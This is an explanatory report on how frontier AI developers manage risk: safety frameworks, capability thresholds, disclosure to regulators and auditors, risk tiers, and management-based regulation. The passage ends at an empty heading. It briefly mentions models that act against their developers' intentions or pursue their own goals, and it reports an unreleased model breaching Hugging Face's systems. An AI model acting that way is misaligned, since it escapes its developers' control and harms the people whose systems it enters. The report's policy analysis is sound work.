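# Common risk management standards for frontier AI developers and what they let regulators and auditors see

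## What frontier developers do to manage risk and what outsiders can see of it

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some of the abilities that make these models useful also make them dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help both the people who repair it and the people who attack it. Developers therefore run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to look for severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also add safeguards to lower the risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or guarding its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft.

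Each developer writes its own rules for managing risk. Many publish them in a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks the company tests for, the results that trigger action and the action that follows. When a company releases a model, it often also publishes a model report, or system card, with the model's test results, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. Governments, auditors and the companies themselves are now deciding how much of this practice should be common to all developers. What outsiders would gain from common standards depends on the work companies do internally and which records of it outsiders receive.

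### The four parts of risk management

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes how developers should manage risk, borrowing practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It has four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the first paper, graded twelve companies' documents against criteria drawn from that framework, and no company came near full marks. The framework is still a good guide to what risk management consists of.

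Suppose a developer is planning a model that it expects to write and analyse software much better than its last one. Risk identification starts with published lists of known AI risks. The developer may drop a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or does not apply, and must write down why. Cyberattack clearly applies to this model, so it stays on the list. Staff then build risk models, which are step-by-step scenarios of how an ability could lead to harm. One scenario might begin with a criminal group asking the model to search a company's software for flaws. The model finds one, and the group turns it into a working attack. Splitting the scenario into steps lets experts estimate a probability for each.

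After a model is trained, testers inside and outside the company also probe it without a fixed list of dangers, which is called open-ended red teaming. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can take in very long texts. It could help someone make a biological weapon by drawing on material it reads during use, even if it learned nothing relevant in training, and a risk model that considered only training would miss this. The records from this part are the exclusions and their justifications, and the risk models, including the methods, experts and scenarios.

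In risk analysis and evaluation, the developer sets a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. In aviation, the regulator sets this limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No AI developer had set such an explicit tolerance when Campos and colleagues wrote. A company without a written tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it picks, but outsiders have no way to determine what it is.

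The developer next turns the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. One threshold in each pair is a level of danger, usually a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The other is the level of protection that must then be in place. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example along these lines: if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must have reached a certain grade of security against theft, so that the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1%. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and protection) determine the third. If the developer cannot reach the required protection, development stops until it can.

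Campos and colleagues would like to express risk tolerance as probability times severity, which is $5 million a year in their example. A 0.01% chance of $50 billion gives the same product, so readers learn more when probability and severity are stated separately. Experts would set the 60% figure, perhaps by judging which tasks a model must be able to do before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large listed company rises by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot establish such links rigorously. For now the figure would be an informed guess, though outsiders could at least dispute it. The tolerance and the thresholds belong in the safety framework.

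Suppose the coding model reaches 63% partway through training. The developer then turns to risk treatment, which means putting the required protections in place and checking that they hold. Containment measures control who can access the model, for instance by isolating the stored weights. Deployment measures limit what users can do with it, through filters on inputs and outputs or checks on who the customers are. Past a certain level of ability, these measures may not be enough, and the developer needs positive evidence that the model will not cause harm. A safety case can provide this through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In early 2025, nobody had shown a method that gave strong guarantees of this kind for large language models.

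Developers test a model throughout training and after release, because new tools and prompting techniques can make a finished model more capable. Testers have to try as hard as a real attacker would. The main document from this testing is the model report. A supporting document, the evaluation protocol, records how often the company tested and by what methods.

Risk governance assigns responsibility for making and checking decisions about risk. One senior manager is responsible for the cyber risk. A different executive, often a chief risk officer, challenges that manager's decisions but does not make them. A board committee oversees both, and internal and external auditors test whether the process works. Staff also need a safe way to raise concerns. A risk register holds much of the daily record. For each risk, it lists the owner, the level of risk before and after safeguards, the indicators,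 the state of the safeguards, and the plan. The register is for internal use. Governance also produces audit reports, incident reports, and public statements about how the company makes decisions.

Campos and colleagues want most of this done before the final training run, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and partly because an approaching release date pressures everyone to compromise. An outsider who first hears of a model on release day has therefore missed the stage when the company made most of its choices.

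Other schemes divide the work differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000, with planning as a separate stage and analysis separate from evaluation. In that scheme, "evaluation" means deciding whether a risk is acceptable, whereas in an AI company it nearly always means a test. A statement that a developer "did its evaluations" can therefore mean either.

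### From voluntary document to legal duty

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. A month later, the British government, which was about to host an international summit on AI safety, was urging companies to publish their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine groups of practices that readers could compare the policies with, and let companies judge which applied to them.

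Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each signatory agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep risk below them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, nine contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no such framework when METR compiled its list of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents.

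Lawmakers then built on these documents. In the EU, duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, with enforcement for new models to follow a year later (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which includes giving a framework to the EU's AI Office. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Illinois also requires yearly audits.

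The legal deadlines had some effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recorded that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the dates approached, though some still lacked quantitative thresholds or independent audits. The frameworks also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and 2026, so anyone checking whether the company kept a promise must first establish which version was in force.

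### What the public, the regulator and the auditor receive

Developers publish their frameworks, model reports and sometimes an outline of an incident. They have decent reasons not to publish everything. A company can safely publish a summary of its tests for dangerous abilities, but the exact methods testers used to draw out those abilities could serve as instructions. Details of the training data are also valuable to competitors.

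Regulators can receive more information than other outsiders. Under practices the UK government outlined in 2023, developers would give authorities complete information, starting before training with the planned computing power, the data and the reasons for thinking the run safe. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar split, in which only governments would receive information about current and upcoming training runs, while other developers and independent experts would also see risk assessments, incidents and safeguards. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that governments still have to build much of the expertise needed to understand what they receive. Existing laws give regulators less than these proposals would, and in the EU the AI Office receives some of the documentation only on request.

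An auditor is an independent party that checks a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, with access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this access include governance records and staff interviews. An auditor therefore sees one company in detail, while a regulator may see less of each company but can look across several. The auditor's full report would go to the company's executives and board and in some cases to a regulator, and the public might get a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessors who see non-public material now usually do so under one-off contracts, and that the developer has considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

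### Disclosure, comparability and verifiability

Kolt and colleagues use "regulatory visibility" to mean that policymakers know enough about AI systems to respond to new risks. The idea is useful for other outsiders too, so here visibility means what any outsider can learn about a developer's risk management. It has three parts. Disclosure means the outsider receives the information. Comparability means they can compare it with information from another developer or an earlier date. Verifiability means they can check whether it is true.

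The developer of the coding model might publish only one sentence, reporting that the model scored 42% on the company's own hacking test, well below its threshold. This discloses a result but doesn't let readers compare or verify it. If a rival's model scores 55% on a different test, that model may be more dangerous, or the test may just be easier. Readers can't check the 42% either, because nobody outside the company has the test or knows how hard the testers pushed the model. A public test would make comparison easier, but a half-hearted attempt would still produce a reassuringly low score. If an auditor reruns the private test and reports only to the board, the auditor can verify the result, but the public learns nothing. Calling a company "transparent" is therefore not very informative without specifying to whom.

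SB 53's disclosure requirements go further than its provisions for verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which argues for a stronger federal law, objects that SB 53 contains no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Whistleblowers can provide useful information, but only if someone inside the company notices a breach and reports it.

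Vague wording can also prevent outsiders from checking whether a company has kept its commitments. The UK government suggested thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies instead used phrases like "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development. Even an auditor with access to all of a company's records could not say for certain whether it had broken a promise to pause "as appropriate".

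### Five things that developers could have in common

Standardisation means making developers use the same definitions, process steps, report formats, tests or thresholds. A rule can standardise any one of these and leave the others to each company, though people often argue for or against "common standards" as if they all had to be adopted together.

| What becomes common | Example | What a developer could still choose |
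|---|---|---|
| Definitions | One meaning of "severe cyber risk" | How to look for it |
| Process steps | Every company builds risk models before training | The methods and the conclusions |
| Report formats | The same headings and fields in every model report | The tests that supply the results |
| Tests | The same hacking tasks, run under the same conditions | The score that triggers action |
| Thresholds | The same trigger for stronger safeguards | Which safeguards to use |

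Existing frameworks define risks in ways that do not translate neatly into one another. OpenAI's framework sorts risks by field: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 distinguishes endogenous, application and derivative risks.

Existing rules tend to standardize one or two of the five. SB 53 standardizes a process step by requiring every large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but it does not set the thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice includes a standard form for documenting models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories provide this form on request to the AI Office and to businesses building on the model. A common format can thus help a regulator without helping the public.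 Aviation has a common threshold, which limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours.

What outsiders can learn from developers' reports depends on which item a rule fixes. Suppose two developers must run the same hacking test under the same conditions but may set their own thresholds. Both models score 55%. The developer with a 50% threshold adds safeguards, while the one with a 60% threshold carries on, and outsiders can see that they responded differently to the same result. Now suppose the rule fixes only the report's format, which includes a box marked "cyber test result". One developer enters 42% and the other 71%, each from its own test. Because the reports look alike, a hurried reader will rank the models by these scores, even though scores from different tests aren't comparable.

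## How frameworks written by each developer limit comparison

Most developers agree that a model able to help someone build a biological weapon would need special protection. Of the twelve safety frameworks METR counted in December 2025, all but Cohere's cover biological or chemical weapons. Outsiders should therefore find it easier to compare developers on this risk than on most others.

### Three thresholds for biological weapons

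The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) each contain two biological thresholds. The lower one covers help with known weapons, and the higher one mainly concerns new weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and METR quotes the first one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from version 3.0 of the company's framework. The table compares the lowest threshold at each company. "Uplift" means the extra ability someone gains by using the model.

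| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| What the help leads to | Making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon, and deploying it | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
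| Baseline | None in the definition | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

Some of the differences in wording probably do not matter. A person with a science degree is much the same as OpenAI's novice. Nobody can distinguish "significantly" from "meaningful" until a company quantifies one of them. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines also look different, but they are nearly equivalent because generative AI was of so little use to would-be attackers in 2021.

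Other differences could change whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold. Suppose a model can guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but gives poor advice on releasing it. It has probably crossed OpenAI's threshold, which covers creating the threat, but probably not Anthropic's, which also requires that the graduate be able to deploy the weapon. Google DeepMind's staff would have to estimate the expected harm, which depends on how many people would try and how many would succeed. Google DeepMind also classifies attackers by resources instead of training, so a trained biologist with little money falls within its threshold but outside the other two.

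The higher thresholds also differ. Anthropic's concerns a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that wants a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent or run laboratory equipment to produce a regulated or new agent with no human involved. A model that could make a known, regulated pathogen in an automated laboratory would therefore be Critical at OpenAI without crossing Anthropic's higher threshold.

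None of these definitions includes a test score, so company staff have to judge whether a model has crossed the line. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations it will use to decide. In October 2024 it replaced pre-set tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, because its most accurate tests kept changing. OpenAI names its tests when it reports on a model. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight for biology and chemistry, including a virology troubleshooting test and a coronavirus cell-entry screen. Readers still have to guess how the scores relate to what a novice could do. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the lower threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

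Companies can also require different amounts of evidence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card says the company treated the product as having reached the lower biological threshold, called "High", although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way. This was a sensible precaution, but it means "High" can describe an ability that testers have demonstrated or one they have not ruled out. If a rival reports that its model is below the threshold, the model may be weaker, or the rival may have waited for stronger evidence.

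At the lower threshold, the two companies respond in similar ways. OpenAI requires strong security controls, and it requires safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access to the model. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on what the model will discuss, access controls, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic keeps these protections whatever its competitors do.

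The developers' responses differ much more at the higher threshold. OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet its Critical standard. Anthropic commits to extending protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model, and to advising policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. It also recommends that every developer adopt security strong enough to resist well-funded attackers, but will not commit to doing so unilaterally. METR lists Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

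Senior executives normally make the final decision at both Anthropic and OpenAI, although the two companies' rules describe the process differently. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. Anthropic makes one exception. If its decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that its models add little to risks that other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

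### Twelve frameworks against one set of criteria

Companies do not use the same terms, so anyone ranking their frameworks has to apply outside criteria. Stelling and colleagues turned the framework by Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria and scored all twelve companies on each, for a total of 780 judgements. For each judgement, they quoted the company's framework, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement, so readers who disagree can see exactly where.

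Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a company would get if it copied the best performer on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median, and it varied considerably between the four parts of risk management.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
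| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from other industries, while much of AI risk analysis is still being developed. If that is right, common rules on who oversees decisions would be easier to write today than ones on how to measure risk.

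Most companies scored near zero on plans to find risks that nobody has yet identified. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the companies set no measurable conditions for words like "severe" and "acceptable". The frameworks also had little on how to handle loss of control, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, and mostly described open research questions instead of safeguards. Independent oversight was also rare. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

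These percentages measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues caution that documents may not reflect practice, that they scored the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that the scoring involved subjective judgement. A company that searches hard for unknown risks but never mentions this in its framework would score badly. A score of 34% also doesn't mean that a company is twice as safe as one with 17%. Anthropic's result is out of date because the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. The study does show how little an outsider could hold each company to on the basis of its framework.

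METR's count of common elements gives a more favorable impression of much the same documents. Besides safeguards and thresholds, it found that all twelve frameworks had provisions on accountability and on updating the policy. Eleven covered the protection of model weights, nine set out when or how often to test, and seven aimed to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Seven frameworks could score zero for internal audit even though all twelve had accountability provisions because the two groups counted different things. METR recorded any intention to set up internal or external oversight, so a company that plans to "explore" outside review can meet that standard without naming a reviewer, while Stelling and colleagues looked for particular mechanisms.

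METR warns that some policies differ substantially despite their shared elements. For example, Cohere's list of risks includes illegal discrimination and insecure code, while Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation and models that pursue their own goals. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, but Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because it wants to be able to adapt while the science is still at an early stage.

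Even when developers use the same labels, they may define them differently. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a level called "High" and a level above it called "Critical". Microsoft rates a model Critical if it greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to build and deliver a known weapon, while OpenAI rates this kind of help to a novice as High. The two scales are closer if OpenAI's novice, who has some technical background, resembles the person with a science education whom Microsoft calls "medium-skilled", but the definitions don't make clear whether that is the case. If one company rates its model "High" and the other rates its model "Critical", the two models could still have the same abilities.

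Definitions of severe harm also differ in scale. OpenAI counts harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets large-scale economic damage at tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, giving existential threats as an example, and addresses the legal definition in California's SB 53 in separate documents. The same phrase can therefore have two meanings across one company's documents.

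### Safeguards that a company specifies later

Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. An outsider can tell from such a promise that the company will act at the threshold, but not whether the action will be enough. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level until it has specified the right safeguards is one example, and the company had to act on it in 2026.

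The case concerned cybersecurity, for which OpenAI's framework has the same halting clause as for biology. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also wrote stricter rules for isolating models from the internet and extended its monitoring. Some Astra training went ahead under the new rules, while many other tasks stayed paused. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

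OpenAI made a considerable sacrifice by slowing down, and it told the public more about the episode than its framework required. But an outsider would struggle to tell whether it kept its promise to halt, because OpenAI wrote the new security standard and judged which work met it within the same few weeks. Outsiders had no earlier text to compare the decision with.

Developers have a reasonable case for waiting to specify their controls. Engineers who list controls years ahead may guess wrong about the model and its attackers, and Anthropic dropped such lists for future levels because it found them too rigid. But without those lists, two companies can both promise "adequate safeguards" and mean very different things, and readers cannot find out until a model arrives. Readers also have to redo their comparisons whenever a developer revises its framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite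 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is rewriting its framework now that models are reaching levels that were hypothetical when the company first described them.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Several companies have made some of their promises conditional on what their rivals do. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for, so it separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. A clause in an earlier version, quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, already let the company reconsider its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold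 without equivalent ones, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

The policy now contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does.
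- If one rival adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay.

Both promises to delay apply only to models that can automate AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would trigger neither. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

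By contrast, OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI may do so if another company has verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google's condition is looser and lets its adoption of its own protocols depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

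An outsider now needs to know a lot about the other companies to understand what any one of them has promised. Checking whether Anthropic must delay would take evidence on the models and safety arguments of every serious rival, much of it private. Anthropic expects to often lack this information. Stelling and colleagues also worry that companies measuring themselves against one another could all lower their standards together.

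The underlying dispute is about what to compare a new model with. A company can measure the risk a model adds to a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, or to whatever is already available. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the second approach allows "risk creep". Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1%, and companies may release any model that adds no more than 0.25 percentage points. Five models in a row each add 0.2 points. Every release passes because each company counts the earlier models as part of the baseline, and the chance of disaster doubles to 2%. With a fixed baseline, the second model would have failed because it would have brought the total increase to 0.4 points.

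The Forum nevertheless gives reasons for letting thresholds move. A developer that holds to a fixed standard is at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to maintain it unless the whole industry adopts one. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a baseline from 2023 gradually becomes outdated. The Forum attributes some of the variation in how companies assess and reduce risk to the different settings in which they build and release models. The Forum represents the developers that fixed thresholds would constrain, but the competitive problem is real, and a company that stops alone may not make anyone safer.

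This argument is about when a company should have to stop, and it has much less force against common ways of reporting. A developer can measure a model against both a fixed baseline and a moving one, publish both results and still decide for itself whether to stop. Anthropic has committed to something close to this. Its regular risk reports must assess, in absolute terms, the risk that remains after safeguards. If the company argues that others already pose similar dangers, it must also set out how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. The Forum thinks the question of baselines might benefit from harmonised practice. One option it describes is for developers to match the current industry standard and share enough about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to know what that standard is.

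### Common risk tiers

A more ambitious proposal would place every company's models on one scale of expected harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which followed a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, describes how this might work. A developer would estimate how likely a model is to cause a given harm and how bad the harm would be, and both estimates would determine the model's tier. The tiers might run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable". In one of the paper's illustrations, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not.

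Developers would first classify a model before training, using a forecast based on its planned computing power and data, and would reclassify it at each later round of testing. Because estimates are uncertain, each tier would include a safety margin, with larger margins for higher tiers.

This method suits cybersecurity fairly well. Organisations already report attacks, and minor harms will probably appear before major ones, so analysts can correct their estimates over time. In other areas, the estimates may be too uncertain to use. Caputo and colleagues would then define tiers by how much of a harmful scenario has become possible or, failing that, by the model's capabilities alone.

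Under a risk budget, a company picks any combination of safeguards that brings its model down to an acceptable tier. This rewards the company for finding cheaper or better safeguards, but an auditor has to check its estimate of how much each one helps. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards at each tier. An auditor could more easily check whether these were in place, but the company might have to pay for a measure that does little to make its own model safer. Caputo and colleagues think mandates may suit a period when the science is weak or regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. They suggest protection against the theft of model weights as one safeguard that might be worth requiring whatever it costs.

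The main benefit of common standards for outsiders is that they could add up risk across companies. If five developers each run a model with an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 5%. That total could be unacceptable even if each model falls in an acceptable tier. Outsiders cannot calculate the total from today's frameworks because companies describe danger in units that cannot be added.

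A shared scale could also create false confidence. Two teams might study the same model and put the chance of serious harm at 4% and 6% because they made different guesses about the number and skill of attackers. With a limit of 5%, one team would release the model and the other would not. Readers would see two different tiers and assume the models differed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that where developers do have numbers for these risks, they often come from experts rather than historical data, so disagreements of this size are plausible. Caputo and colleagues propose that government AI institutes supply some of the inputs, such as estimates of what malicious groups can do. This would remove one source of disagreement, and publishing the remaining assumptions would let outsiders find the others.

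Someone would also have to decide how much risk is unacceptable. Companies currently decide this themselves, but Caputo and colleagues argue that the decision should be made by governments and through public deliberation, because the public bears the risk. Anthropic takes a similar view in its own policy, warning that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It concludes that third parties should probably determine which companies must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.

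## Why rules leave developers room, and how flexible duties work

A government that takes over some of these decisions still has to choose how much of each to write into its rules. Suppose it wants to stop thieves from stealing the weights of a dangerous model. A prescriptive rule would require every developer to take specific measures, such as keeping the weights on machines with no internet connection and having two employees approve each copy. A performance-based rule would require a result, which the government might test by giving a team of its hackers three months and a fixed budget to steal the weights. The developer would comply if the hackers failed. A management-based rule would require the developer to work out how thieves could get in, choose its own protections, write down the plan and, usually, follow it.

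Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, named this last approach after studying American rules on food, chemical accidents and pollution. Their food example closely resembles a safety framework. Government inspectors used to check carcasses in meat plants by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. Under rules from 1996, each plant must chart its production, find the points where it can control a hazard, set its own limit at each point, and plan what to do if it exceeds one. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

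### Which kind of rule suits frontier AI

Coglianese and Lazer base the choice of rule on whether the regulator can measure the outcome it cares about and how much firms' operations vary. If measurement is cheap, a performance-based rule usually works best, because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply. The regulator can also measure something that closely tracks the harm, such as the fuel a plant burns, from which it can calculate carbon dioxide emissions. Prescriptive rules suit industries where firms operate in similar ways and technology changes slowly, because one good method will work for nearly all of them. The case for management-based rules is strong when the outcome is hard to measure and operations vary between firms or over time.

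For frontier AI, the outcome that matters most is the chance of a catastrophe. Regulators cannot measure that chance by counting catastrophes that have not happened, so they have to rely on indirect measures such as test scores. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously link these measures to a probability of harm. A regulator could measure the computing power used in training, but this is a much poorer guide to harm than fuel use is to carbon dioxide emissions.

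Frontier AI as a whole seems well suited to management-based rules, even though the industry looks fairly uniform at any given time, with few developers building broadly similar models. Their methods change quickly, which is why Anthropic gave up its pre-set tests. Developers also release models in different ways, and a rule requiring filters on a company's servers would have no effect on a model whose weights anyone can download.

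The best kind of rule can differ from one duty to another. Thieves attack AI companies' servers in many of the same ways they attack other companies', so a regulator could prescribe some of the protections for model weights. It could also test directly whether a filter stops a known trick. But no regulator can yet measure the chance that a model will escape its developer's control, so a good plan may be the most a rule can demand for that risk. One law can combine these approaches. The US Department of Agriculture adds limits on E. coli and Salmonella to its planning rules for meat plants. Coglianese and Lazer explain that the limits would not be enough alone, because testers take few samples and some meat ships before the laboratory results arrive. AI testers likewise sample only a few of the ways customers will use a model.

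Regulators also have to decide how specific their requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from high-level principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, to specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous abilities by a named protocol. Specific rules are easier for companies to interpret and for regulators to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer but take more work to enforce, because each case requires judgment. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. Over time, the requirements should probably become more specific.

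This advice assumes that people understand the risks poorly, that safety practices are new and that developers are best placed to improve them. These conditions may end sooner for some practices than for others, so the rules on securing weights could become specific years before the rules on loss of control. The advice also depends on close supervision, because a government that adopts broad principles without it mostly has to take companies' word for what the principles require. Someone also needs the power to tighten the rules later. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 is hard to update, and wants federal agencies to be able to turn good practices that emerge from companies' commitments into standards that bind everyone.

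### Whether a duty to plan changes behaviour

A management-based law can require a firm to plan, to carry out its plan, or both. Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model of a firm's incentives to show why the choice matters. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that studying its operations will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm does it if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it, the study's average value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm is better off not doing the study.

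An AI developer can face the same incentive. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs little compared with delaying its release by three months. If a law only requires developers to act on the dangers they find, they have a reason to search less thoroughly. The law therefore has to require the search too, and the regulator has to be able to tell a serious search from a token one. Coglianese and Lazer suggest punishing firms that falsify data, protecting whistleblowers and taking some measurements independently.

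A duty to plan can be enough when the firm gains from what it finds. Massachusetts requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but not to carry out the plan. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, though this would include facilities that carried out only a few. Many of these projects saved money. A developer that finds its model can help attackers often gains nothing by reporting it, so a duty to plan without a duty to act would probably achieve less in AI.

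The best evidence that these laws work comes from the same field. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used this variation to compare changes in total toxic releases, efforts to prevent pollution, and the number of chemicals reported at just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants. Plants under the new rules cut the total weight of their releases by more than other plants and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

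Looking at changes within plants is a good design because plants that were always dirtier than their neighbours can't distort the result. But states that passed such laws may have put other pressure on polluters at the same time. Plants also report the figures themselves to a federal inventory. A related working paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A total in pounds also doesn't account for how toxic each chemical is.

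Bennear's result is encouraging for flexible rules in general, but her study would be hard to repeat for AI. She had data on tens of thousands of plants, with a yearly figure for each one's harmful output. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and nobody has a yearly figure for how close each one came to a disaster. If management-based rules fail in AI, researchers may not be able to tell from the outcomes until something has gone badly wrong. Until then, regulators will have to judge the rules by the quality of developers' plans and the work behind them.

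### What the arguments for flexibility justify

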